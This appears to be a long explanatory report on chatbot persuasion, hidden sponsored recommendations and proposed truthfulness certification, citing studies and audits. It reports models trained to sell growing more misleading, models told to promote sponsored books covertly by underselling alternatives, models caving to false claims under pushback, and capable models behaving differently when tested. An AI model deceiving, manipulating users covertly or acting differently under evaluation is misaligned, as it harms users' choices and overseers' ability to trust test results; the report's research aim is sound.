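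The table shows the results of a second version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message. This version usually worked slightly better. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's messages to the original model's, so 50% would mean no gain. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material for misleading or false content.

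| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to remain truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Populist language in the election messages also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

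The paper's summary makes the result sound more dramatic by reporting that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different training runs of Llama, and the 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The summary's election figures also pair a gain from Llama with harms from Qwen. Its social media figures do come from a single run, in which Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, an increase of about 31 false posts per thousand.

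The sales results only weakly support the idea that misleading claims drive success. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers. This resembles the levers study, where inaccuracy looked like a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain was not just a quirk of the simulated audience.

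The experiment broadly supports Evans and colleagues' prediction about the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size in a real shop. The models were small and made only one pass through the training examples, whereas a company could keep training for months. On the other hand, the simulated customers never received the product, so they could not return it or leave a bad review.

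### Do shoppers notice?

The best evidence on how people respond comes from Salvi and colleagues. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which the participants expected to receive. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

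| Version | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | At the top of each page, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | First in the list, with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Model told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
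| Chat, hidden persuasion | Model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People named the books they thought the model had promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the ordinary persuasion version, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the model had promoted.

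Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself. The effect was large when the researchers told the model to persuade, and it was similar for all five models. When told to hide its intent, the model was about a third less successful but still much more successful than search, and fewer than one in ten participants could tell which books it was promoting.

The models promoted the sponsored books with enthusiastic, personalised descriptions. They undersold the other books by adding caveats or describing them flatly in a sentence or two. These two ways of underselling were the tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book, though the models chose their own tactics, so the associations may not be causal. The models rarely made things up, so a fact-checker would have found little to correct, as with the bottling company's answer about groundwater.

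An earlier experiment tested ads in conversations that weren't about shopping. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as writing a story or planning meals. For some participants, the chatbot worked brands into its replies, and some of these participants also got a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. Between 67% and 88% of people who got ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those with the link didn't notice it, and at most four people clicked on it. One person whose story featured Marvel thought the mention was simply relevant.

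Each version of this experiment had only about 30 participants, and the researchers didn't measure what anyone bought. The ads also appeared unusually often, almost eight times in an average conversation. People might find rarer ads less annoying but harder to spot.

### Is a chatbot any worse than a salesperson?

OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access to ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use each week and which is expensive to run. Free access is a real benefit, especially for people who can't afford a subscription. But an audit with 91 simulated accounts found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

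The argument that advertising pays for free access supports ads beside the answer better than promotion inside it. ChatGPT reached a $1 billion revenue rate from ads that OpenAI keeps separate from the reply. A company might earn more by selling recommendations within the answer, but to use this argument it would need to show that free access depended on the extra revenue.

The other reply is that an assistant that openly works for a seller is no worse than a salesperson. Shops have always employed people to recommend the products they most want to sell, and customers make allowances for it. The book experiment partly supports this reply. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those whom a model had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they were probably about as good as the alternatives. Steering someone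 from one suitable novel to another does little harm compared with steering her to a flight at twice the price.

But the reply depends on customers discounting the assistant's advice once they know whom it serves, and in the experiment they barely did. The warning and labels lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no effect. The disclosure version ran two weeks after the undisclosed one with new participants, so something other than disclosure may have affected the result. The data are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points, but even that would have left sponsored books far more popular than in search.

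The low detection score in that version is harder to interpret, because some people may have seen the label but not reported bias because they still thought the recommendation fair. The label doesn't seem to have given people all the information they wanted, though. After the researchers explained the experiment and named the sponsored books, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, including the one with labels. Only about a third had kept their book before the explanation, so the fall was equal to roughly one in seven of them. Annoyance at hearing about manipulation may explain part of the fall, but with ordinary search the share fell by only 1.2 points.

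The book experiment had no human salespeople, so it can't show whether a chatbot is worse than one. The closest comparisons are the contests described earlier, in which models raised more money than professional canvassers and misled quiz players more often than paid humans did. Customers can also usually tell whom a salesperson works for, whereas the resident may have asked the same assistant about her child's homework that morning and have good reason to trust it.

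A label can also be attached to the wrong product. In the book experiment, it marked the titles the model praised, but much of the slant was in what the model wrote about the others. If the resident sees "Sponsored" next to the company's filter, she may discount the praise for it, but the label doesn't warn her about the caveats the assistant added to the other four.

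## What would it mean to certify that an AI tells the truth?

A "Sponsored" label identifies a paid recommendation, but the resident still has to work out which claims about the filter are true. A certificate of truthfulness would help her do that. The most detailed plan for one is *Truthful AI*, the 2021 paper in which Evans and colleagues also warned about training models on sales. They wrote it a year before ChatGPT came out, and their main example of a language model was GPT-3, which answered a question about broken mirrors by predicting seven years of bad luck.

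"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on statements challenged after release.

### Truthfulness instead of honesty

People usually demand honesty from each other and forgive sincere mistakes, so it might seem natural to ask only that a machine's statements match its beliefs.

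To certify that an AI system is honest, a certifier would have to find out what it believes. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers can sometimes tell what a model treats as true by examining its internals. Where they can't, honesty is "operationally undefined". A developer who wanted to deceive people would then have a reason to build a system that nobody could interpret.

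An honest system can also hold false beliefs that suit its owner. Suppose the bottling company trains its bot on documents that describe every well in the county as full. The bot then believes no well has run dry, and passes an honesty test when it tells the resident so. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. This doesn't help the company under a truthfulness standard, because the certifier checks the bot's statement against the actual state of the wells.

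A truthfulness standard also makes it easier to assign responsibility. A shopping assistant may use one program to collect product data, another to rank the products and a language model to describe them. If the first program supplies a false claim about a filter, the model may repeat it without any part of the system lying. The company that runs the system would still have to answer for the claim under a truthfulness standard.

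Certifiers could also test for honesty where they have the means. A system that occasionally contradicts its own beliefs may do so when falsehoods are most useful.

### Statements instead of harm

Many laws against lying require proof that the speaker intended to deceive, that the lie did damage, or both. Intent is hard to establish for a language model, and damage takes a lot of work to trace. Suppose the company's bot tells residents that no household well has run dry, and the measure narrowly fails. Proving harm would require showing that residents believed the bot, that enough of them changed their votes, and that somebody lost water as a result. An adjudicator needs only the county's well records to check whether the statement is true. A rule based on harm would also miss people who never discover that a bot deceived them.

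Because the rule ignores harm, it also covers useful falsehoods, such as fiction and white lies. A system could avoid the problem with fiction by introducing a story as a story. It could protect someone's privacy by declining to answer, but it would have to decline every time, since an occasional refusal would give the secret away. Evans and colleagues would also allow a few supervised exceptions, such as for undercover police with a court order.

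### When a falsehood is negligent

Nobody always knows whether a statement is false, so an adjudicator can only judge whether it was too likely to be false. The acceptable risk depends on the subject, because people need more reliable answers about the law than about what to watch on television. It would also be unfair to penalise a system for an error that no AI of its time could have avoided. But a company can't excuse a falsehood by pointing out that it chose a weak model, because its system is compared with AI systems in general. The system's reason for making the statement doesn't matter.

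In one version of the test, evaluators who have all the evidence score the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and so does a benchmark group of AI systems with limited time and information. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a pass mark.

Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and the bot writes, "No household well has run dry in years." The evaluators score this 0.02. The benchmark systems can read the county's public records, which list forty dry wells, and score it 0.05, so the falsehood is negligent. If the county had not yet published those records, the benchmark systems might have given it 0.7, and the statement would still be false but not negligent. As AI improves, the benchmark systems will recognise more falsehoods, so more of them will count as negligent.

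For an ambiguous statement, evaluators would weight the accuracy of each meaning by how likely a listener is to understand it that way. If the bot writes, "The wells have never run dry", perhaps 70% of residents will think of household wells (accuracy 0.05) and 30% of the plant's own wells (accuracy 0.95). The combined score is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32, so the statement fails even if the company says it meant its own wells.

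Some questions have no agreed answer, such as how minimum wages affect employment. For these, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfidence and allowing almost any opinion that comes with suitable caveats. A system could suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. This rule protects unpopular views that may turn out to be right, but it also gives companies an incentive to surround every sentence with warnings that people will ignore, as they ignore terms of service. Evans and colleagues hope that customers will prefer systems with fewer caveats.

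### What certifiers and adjudicators need

A certifier needs thorough access to a system before its release, and perhaps to records of its training. It then has to test the system on a wide range of questions. *Lumos* (2025), for example, describes a programming language for writing such tests that use randomly drawn prompts.

The certifier must also make sure that the company later runs the system that passed. Users can't inspect software on a distant server, and computer security offers no general way to verify what is running there without trusting some part of the hardware or software. The certifier can instead audit companies occasionally and withdraw the certificate from any that swap systems. A user's browser could automatically check who runs a bot, whether a recognised certifier has approved it, and whether the company has ever lost a certificate.

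Even an honest certifier can miss falsehoods in situations unlike its tests. It might ask ten thousand questions about medicine and history and none about a county ballot measure. A developer could also build a system that lies only in certain situations, much as Volkswagen built cars that controlled their emissions properly only during tests. A system can now behave differently under test even if its developer is honest. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, warn that the most capable models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

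Adjudicators avoid this problem because they judge what a system told real people. They need a recording of the statement and its context, local evidence about whether it was true, and the power to impose a penalty. They would also have to handle a great many complaints. Evans and colleagues suggest cheap automated checks that predict how a full investigation would end, with expert panels or juries for the few cases that remain uncertain. The recordings are a serious privacy problem, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want a tribunal to read, though automated checks could reduce how many recordings a person sees.

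An adjudicator never hears about a falsehood that nobody challenges. A conversational system can tell the truth to a hydrologist and lie to a resident who has not followed the debate, so the people most likely to complain never see the lie. A ruling may also come too late, for example if the adjudicator finds against the bottling company in December, after the county voted in November.

Both institutions could be misused. A certifier could approve only systems that a developer had "brainwashed" into holding approved opinions, and an adjudicator could censor individual claims. Incompetence could have similar results if early mistakes became binding precedents. Evans and colleagues therefore want rulings to stay open to new evidence. They also suggest several competing bodies, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia, partly to make it harder for a government to take control.

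Independent testers could also help certifiers and adjudicators by probing public systems for falsehoods, as consumer groups test appliances. They could publish the failures and refer them to an adjudicator. This would catch some falsehoods before ordinary users saw them.

### Who would have to take part

The lightest form of certification is optional, and companies display the certificate to attract customers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that without a certificate, AI is a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Buyers discount every company's claims equally, so a company that spends more on reliability can't charge more for it. A credible certificate would let that company prove its product is more reliable.

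But the bottling company has no reason to apply for a certificate, so an optional scheme helps the resident only if she notices that the company's bot doesn't have one. Customers may also demand too little truthfulness, because using a truthful system helps make AI statements in general more trustworthy, and most of that benefit goes to other people.

A mandatory standard would cover every system in a sector, such as AI that sells holidays, or in a whole country, so nobody would have to look for a certificate. But the more systems it covered, the more damage a bad rule could do, and removing it could take years. If the standard were expensive to meet and easy to evade, it would mostly hurt the companies that tried to comply.

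An app store could impose the same requirement without a law by admitting only certified systems. Its customers would benefit even if they had never heard of the certificate. Evans and colleagues consider such "walled gardens" one way to maintain high standards once many organisations have capable AI. However, the store's owner would gain a lot of power over which answers people can get. A campaign could also avoid the store by putting its groundwater bots on its own website or having them send text messages.

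#### A stricter tier

In a footnote, Evans and colleagues suggest that standards could come in tiers. Systems meeting a strict "impartial" standard would largely avoid controversial statements. Others could discuss disputed questions under a looser standard if they avoided glaring falsehoods and added appropriate caveats. The purpose is to protect public trust, because if a certified system confidently contradicts what half its audience believes, that half may stop trusting all certificates.

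An assistant with the impartial certificate could tell the resident how far the water table has fallen, but it would probably decline to tell her how to vote. That may be the right behaviour for a general assistant. But "impartial" here means avoiding controversy rather than covering both sides. All six facts in the groundwater example are uncontroversial, so a bot might qualify even if it listed only the three that favour the plant, which are its jobs, its taxes and the farms' water use.

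### The company's answer under this standard

An adjudicator who applied the negligence standard to the bottling company's bot might reach these rulings:

| What the bot writes | Probable ruling |
|---|---|
| "No household well has run dry in years" | Negligent falsehood, because public records list forty dry wells |
| "The cap would clearly do more harm than good" | Possibly negligent, because it is overconfident about a disputed question |
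| "The cap may do more harm than good, though many residents disagree" | Acceptable |
| "The plant employs 140 people", with no mention of the wells | Acceptable |

The standard goes further than an ordinary fact-check, which would ignore the second statement as an opinion. But it doesn't address the bot's answer in the original example, where every sentence was true but none mentioned the dry wells.

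Evans and colleagues knew about this gap. They want AI systems to meet their broader standard, which also rules out misleading people with true statements, but they consider it too vague to enforce fairly. A company couldn't know in advance what would count as a violation, and an adjudicator could find a violation in almost any answer.

Evans and colleagues propose a partial remedy they call truthfulness amplification, in which the user questions the system about its own answer. The resident might ask whether a day of independent research would change her mind, or whether a respected auditor would consider the answer misleading. If such an auditor had published enough rulings, the second question would have a clear true answer. The bot would have to give that answer, state a negligent falsehood, or refuse. Evans and colleagues hope that refusing would look suspicious.

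This is clever because it turns an argument about balance into a statement an adjudicator can check. But it protects only people who already suspect something. Most of the e-book shoppers a chatbot steered towards sponsored titles reported no bias, so they would have had no reason to ask. The company could also instruct its bot to discuss only the measure's effect on jobs, which would make a refusal look like an ordinary limit of the product.

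A certificate could make the company's answer more persuasive. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that stricter accuracy requirements may increase the risk that users trust misinformation, because accuracy in a narrow sense is not the same as truth. If the resident knows that a certifier has approved the bot, she has less reason to seek a second opinion, which would tell her about the missing wells. Evans and colleagues accept a related risk, that people who trust certified systems will suffer more from the rare falsehoods that remain, but they expect the total harm to fall. That is plausible for falsehoods, which the standard would make less common, but less so for selective truth, which the standard would not restrict and might encourage.

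### Rules that could cover omissions

The simplest addition would be a duty to name the party a system serves. Who pays for a bot is a matter of fact that an adjudicator could check, and a false answer would already count as a negligent falsehood. However, the company could fund a group called Citizens for Affordable Water and have the bot name that group instead. The rule would have to require the bot to name the original source of the money, which takes investigation to verify. Disclosure can also make accurate arguments less persuasive, as happened to ChatGPT's corrections when people suspected it of favouring the other party. Even if the resident learns that the bot works for the bottling company, she still doesn't know about the dry wells.

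A standard of balance would apply to the answer itself. Certifiers could use the "flip test" from Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals for AI tools that help people decide what to trust. The certifier gives a model two versions of the same scenario, swapping which organisation holds which position. For example, the certifier might ask an assistant about a pumping cap that the bottling company opposes, then about an identical cap that it supports. An assistant that favours the company's position both times is biased towards the company, and the certifier can establish this without deciding whether a cap is a good idea.

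A flip test can't show whether an answer left out something important. For that, the certifier needs a list of relevant facts, which the two campaigns would dispute. Balance can also mislead, because an answer that gave equal space to a conspiracy theory and the evidence against it would leave people worse informed. A general duty of balance would also prohibit a Yes campaign from running a bot that argues for Yes, which is an ordinary form of politics.

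A duty to state the strongest opposing fact would leave more room for advocacy. The company's bot could argue against the cap as long as it mentioned that forty household wells had run dry. The American Bar Association's model rules contain a stronger duty for lawyers in a similar situation. A lawyer can usually leave unfavourable facts to the opposing side, but when only one side appears before the judge, the lawyer must disclose all material facts, including the unfavourable ones. A resident who consults a single chatbot is in much the same position as that judge.

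A bot could easily obey this duty without changing much. The models in the *JANUS* test already mentioned nearly all the adverse facts, but often put them lower down or in softer words. The company's bot could comply by writing, near the end, that "some wells were affected by a dry summer". To prevent this, the rule would have to specify where the fact appears and how the bot words it, which would bring back most of the disputes about balance.

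These duties suit different systems. A bot that openly argues for a campaign should have to name its backers so that people can look for the other side. An assistant that presents itself as neutral has less justification for leaving things out, so it makes more sense to test it for balance. The company's bot causes the most trouble because it argues for a side while presenting itself as neutral, a combination that a certifier could at least refuse to allow.

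Readers could check what an AI tells them without the AI company's cooperation. Forethought describes software that would look up the relevant background for any page, then highlight selective quotation, buried assumptions and other misleading rhetoric. Checking everything a person reads in an hour might take 3 million tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge for), which would cost between a dollar and hundreds of dollars at late-2025 prices. That would be affordable for a document with thousands of readers, but a chatbot writes each answer for one person, so the cost couldn't be shared.

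### What has changed since 2021

Evans and colleagues distinguished between a world in which a few organisations control the capable AI systems and one in which many do. In the first, a government could regulate those organisations, or public opinion could restrain them. Evans and colleagues expected the second to follow before long, and it has. A small campaign group can now run a persuasive open model on a laptop. A country can require OpenAI to certify ChatGPT, but it can't easily find everyone who has downloaded an open model.

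A certificate could still be useful in this second world as a mark that impostors can't copy. People could set their email or phone to filter out messages from uncertified AI. But a covert operator would claim that its personas were human. Forty fake residents in a county's online groups, for example, wouldn't need certificates, because people don't expect their neighbours to have them.

Most people now use language models through a company's product, with that company's system prompt. GPT-4o made far fewer false claims in support of conspiracy theories when researchers told it to be accurate than when they let it invent evidence. A certifier who tested the model under the first instruction would have learned little about its behaviour under the second.

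Evans and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They would hold the developer or the operator responsible for a negligent falsehood, depending on which of them caused it. That works for adjudication, since the operator can usually be identified afterward. Certification is harder because the certifier would have to test each operator's version and repeat the tests whenever the operator changed its instructions. A developer could instead train a model to stay truthful whatever its operator wants. GPT-5.2 came fairly close, as it mostly did not promote conspiracy theories even when told to. But an operator who dislikes such a model can choose another one.

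### Certificates that exist

No general certificate of truthfulness seems to be in use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing ways of governing AI, including laws, technical standards, tests and consumer labels, and described none of them as certifying that a system tells the truth. Most concern how an organisation manages risk. Only one, the Swiss-developed Digital Trust Label, gives consumers a recognised mark.

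Their own proposal is a tiered certificate for AI systems as people use them, with regular checks after release. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that careful companies already collect, and higher tiers would require proof that a system benefits people. Evans and colleagues avoided judging effects because they are expensive to trace. But testing effects could catch the company's bot even if checking its statements did not. A certifier could ask residents to use the bot and then name the main arguments on each side. Residents who had never heard about the wells would do badly. Such a test needs human participants for every topic and every version of the bot, so it would suit only important cases.

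AIUC-1, a private standard for language agents, may be the closest thing to a truthfulness certificate. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, certified companies must have outside experts evaluate their systems at least every three months for hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model makes up. Outside evaluators must also test for deception and bias. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* reports that the company's voice agents went through 5,835 tests to earn the certificate, which also made insurance available for agents its customers deploy. BSI, a standards body, audits applicants' policies and procedures.

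Insurance gives companies a reason to apply for certification even if consumers don't notice the logo. But AIUC-1 mainly serves businesses that buy AI agents and want to avoid expensive mistakes. A bot can mislead people without hallucinating, for example by carefully leaving out the dry wells. The certificate is also new, and *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that its value will depend on its governance and on whether the market accepts it.

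Consumer Reports has written narrower principles for AI in financial services, under which products should not invent figures or account details and should warn users when information may be out of date. A standard is easier to write for a field like this, where a bank balance or an interest payment has one right answer.

Governments have begun to experiment with independent verification of AI systems, though not of their truthfulness. In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations verify whether AI systems meet objectives set by the state. The state's Department of Consumer Protection will run it, according to Fathom, which advocates this approach. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. This resembles the "regulatory markets" that Evans and colleagues discussed, in which a government sets the standard and licenses private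 bodies to enforce it. If the pilot works, a state could in principle add truthfulness to the objectives, but it would then have to define truthfulness.

### Certifying the source instead

A certifier could also assess the publications that a chatbot relies on. NewsGuard, the company that tested chatbots on Pravda's false claims, rates news sites on whether they repeatedly publish falsehoods, correct their errors, separate news from opinion and disclose their owners. The Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders started, has outside auditors check a newsroom's procedures against a published standard, but it doesn't judge whether individual articles are true.

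News sources are in some ways easier to assess than models, because a newspaper prints the same article for every reader, puts its name on it and builds a record over years. A chatbot that draws its facts from approved sources could gain some of their reliability. As Evans and colleagues note, this moves much of the problem of truthfulness to the choice of sources. That choice is contentious, and American conservatives, for example, have accused NewsGuard of bias against right-wing outlets.

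Forethought also suggests rating individual public figures and organisations, topic by topic. Software would sample their past statements and check whether their factual claims matched the primary sources, their predictions came true and they kept their promises. People might then want to protect a good score. But the ratings might also reward people for saying only safe and boring things, so Forethought suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims.

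A model can give an unfair answer even from good sources, by misreporting an article or using accurate ones selectively. The bottling company's bot could cite a certified newspaper on the plant's 140 jobs and ignore the same paper's report on the wells. A small county may have no certified newspaper, so the assistant would have to rely on the county's website, the two campaigns and whatever pages the company had written for it.

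## How could truthfulness be tested, and by whom?

A certifier can't check every answer a chatbot will give, so a certificate of truthfulness has to be based on a sample. The obvious measure is the share of the chatbot's factual claims that are false.

### Estimating a rate of false claims

Suppose a certifier wants to estimate this share for the bottling company's bot. The work has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the questions that residents ask the bot.
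2. Split each answer into checkable claims. "The plant employs 140 people and has never exceeded its permit" contains two.
3. Check each claim against sources chosen in advance, such as county records.
4. Divide the number of false claims by the number checked.

If the certifier checks 300 claims and finds no errors, the bot may still make some, but the certifier can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. If 1% of its claims were false, the chance that 300 independent claims would all be true would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make that even less likely. In general, finding no errors in n claims supports an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims. If the certifier finds six errors in 300 claims, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

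Even a 1% rate would be noticeable in use. If each answer contained ten claims, about one answer in ten would include a falsehood.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. If the 300 claims come from 30 answers, a single misreading of the measure could make all ten claims in an answer wrong. In the worst case, the certifier has only 30 independent observations, and the limit rises to about 10%. Checking one claim from each of 300 answers would avoid this.

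### When a model does the checking

Checking answers by hand takes many people. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), an audit by members of the European Broadcasting Union, 271 journalists rated about 3,000 answers. Many tests therefore use a second model as the judge. The judge in the levers study agreed well with professional fact-checkers overall, but a judge can do that and still make many individual mistakes.

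*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for an automated judge that looks for errors in answers about images. The judge caught 78% of the errors that human raters found, and wrongly flagged 18% of the material that the raters considered correct.

Suppose a judge with this record checks 1,000 claims, 20 of them false. It will flag about 16 of the false claims and about 173 of the true ones. Counting every flag as an error would give an error rate of 19%, when the real rate is 2%. People would have to recheck everything the judge flagged, and a sample of the rest to estimate what it missed. Judges may do better on plain text than on images. But as models become more accurate, a growing share of the flags will be false alarms, so certifiers will still need human checkers.

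### Why a good result may not carry over

A sample of questions is good evidence only about the kind of question it was drawn from. In the EBU and BBC audit, the share of answers with a significant problem other than sourcing ranged from 9%, for a question about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup, to 48%, for one about whether Trump was starting a trade war. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a study of scientific topics with a broad consensus, in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a study in which models failed 57% of the financial questions.

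Local questions may be especially risky because models depend on what other people have published, and a county groundwater measure, for example, may never be fact-checked. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. But a correction doesn't always help. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, and several repeated misinformation both before and after the charity had written about it.

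A model's answers can also change during a conversation. All 15 models in a study backed by UNESCO and University College London abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026). Testers would miss this if they asked each question only once.

The system prompt can also affect truthfulness, as it did when GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, and even a harmless instruction can have an effect. The ODI, a British data institute, tested 11 models on questions about public services and found that making them write less sometimes made them less accurate.

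A model's score can fall after an update. On the FACTS tests, GPT-5 scored 61.8 and its successor GPT-5.1 only 49.4. Gemini 3 Pro did better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but worse at keeping to the contents of a document it had been given. A certifier would therefore have to repeat at least part of the test for every new version.

### Scores in late 2026

Models have become much better at recalling facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this without web access. Its score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer carries no penalty. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become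 too easy.

Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the rest. The test also includes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, 4%, which means that it rarely makes up an answer when it doesn't know one, not that 4% of its claims are false. Fable's figures imply a rate of more than half, although it has the highest net score. A certifier would have to choose between a model that knows more and one that guesses less.

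Developers could inflate their scores by training on the test questions, so Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so memorisation doesn't seem to be a serious problem here.

FACTS, which Google built, covers a wider range of tasks. In December 2025, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 83.8% on questions it could research online, 76.4% on recall, 69.0% on keeping to a document and 46.1% on questions about images. Google's models took the top two places, and Kaggle, which Google owns, runs the test. But Gemini 3 Pro also led Artificial Analysis's test at the time, so favouritism probably doesn't explain its lead.

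Benchmarks tend to use questions with one short, undisputed answer. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a set of 1,000 questions, about three quarters of which ask for a date, person, number or place. A model could answer all of them correctly and still give a slanted account of a ballot measure.

The image questions in FACTS come closer to testing for omissions. Human annotators first list the essential facts, and an answer counts as accurate only if it covers enough of them and contradicts none. When Cheng and colleagues compared their automated judge with people, they required at least half of the essential facts. The bottling company's answer would pass, because it mentions four of the six facts about the measure and omits only the dry wells and the plant's low water price. To reject this answer, a certifier would have to require that answers mention the dry wells.

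### Audits of answers about the news

The EBU and BBC audit tested AI assistants under conditions closer to ordinary use. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers.

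This figure includes problems other than false answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's. About 20% had significant problems with accuracy, and 14% lacked context that a non-expert would need. The company's answer about groundwater would probably fail the test of context. This test relies on a journalist's judgement, but it can catch omissions that a count of false claims would miss. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a similar problem in other audits, where chatbots got facts right but subtly legitimised conspiracy theories through poor context and judgement.

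The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they have some reason to judge the chatbots harshly. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which may have produced sourcing errors that ordinary users wouldn't see. But they chose common questions rather than trick ones, and they also found improvement. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second.

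The companies have since replaced the models that the broadcasters tested. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

Two smaller tests are more recent. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. Abu-Fadel reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The first page of search results failed 18 times in 120 (15%). Google objected that such questions are rare, which is a fair point about how often ordinary users would see these errors. The comparison with search is still useful because people who stop asking a chatbot will look elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do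 chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found little evidence that using chatbots for political information left people less informed.

The other test is Full Fact's new benchmark, reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The charity put 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. No model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions, but some gave outdated information or presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Seventy days of questions would produce 1,540 answers per model, which is enough to show whether a model's answers change from day to day, but they cover only 22 questions.

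### Tests of political even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published tests of whether their models favour one political side. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. One request might be for an essay defending a Republican policy, and the other for one defending the Democratic alternative. Another model then judged whether the tested model had answered both requests equally thoroughly and willingly. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views, which 46% of Opus 4.1's did.

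In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its own models with about 500 questions it had written on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. A model scored the answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully and amplifying the user's slant. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. It also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

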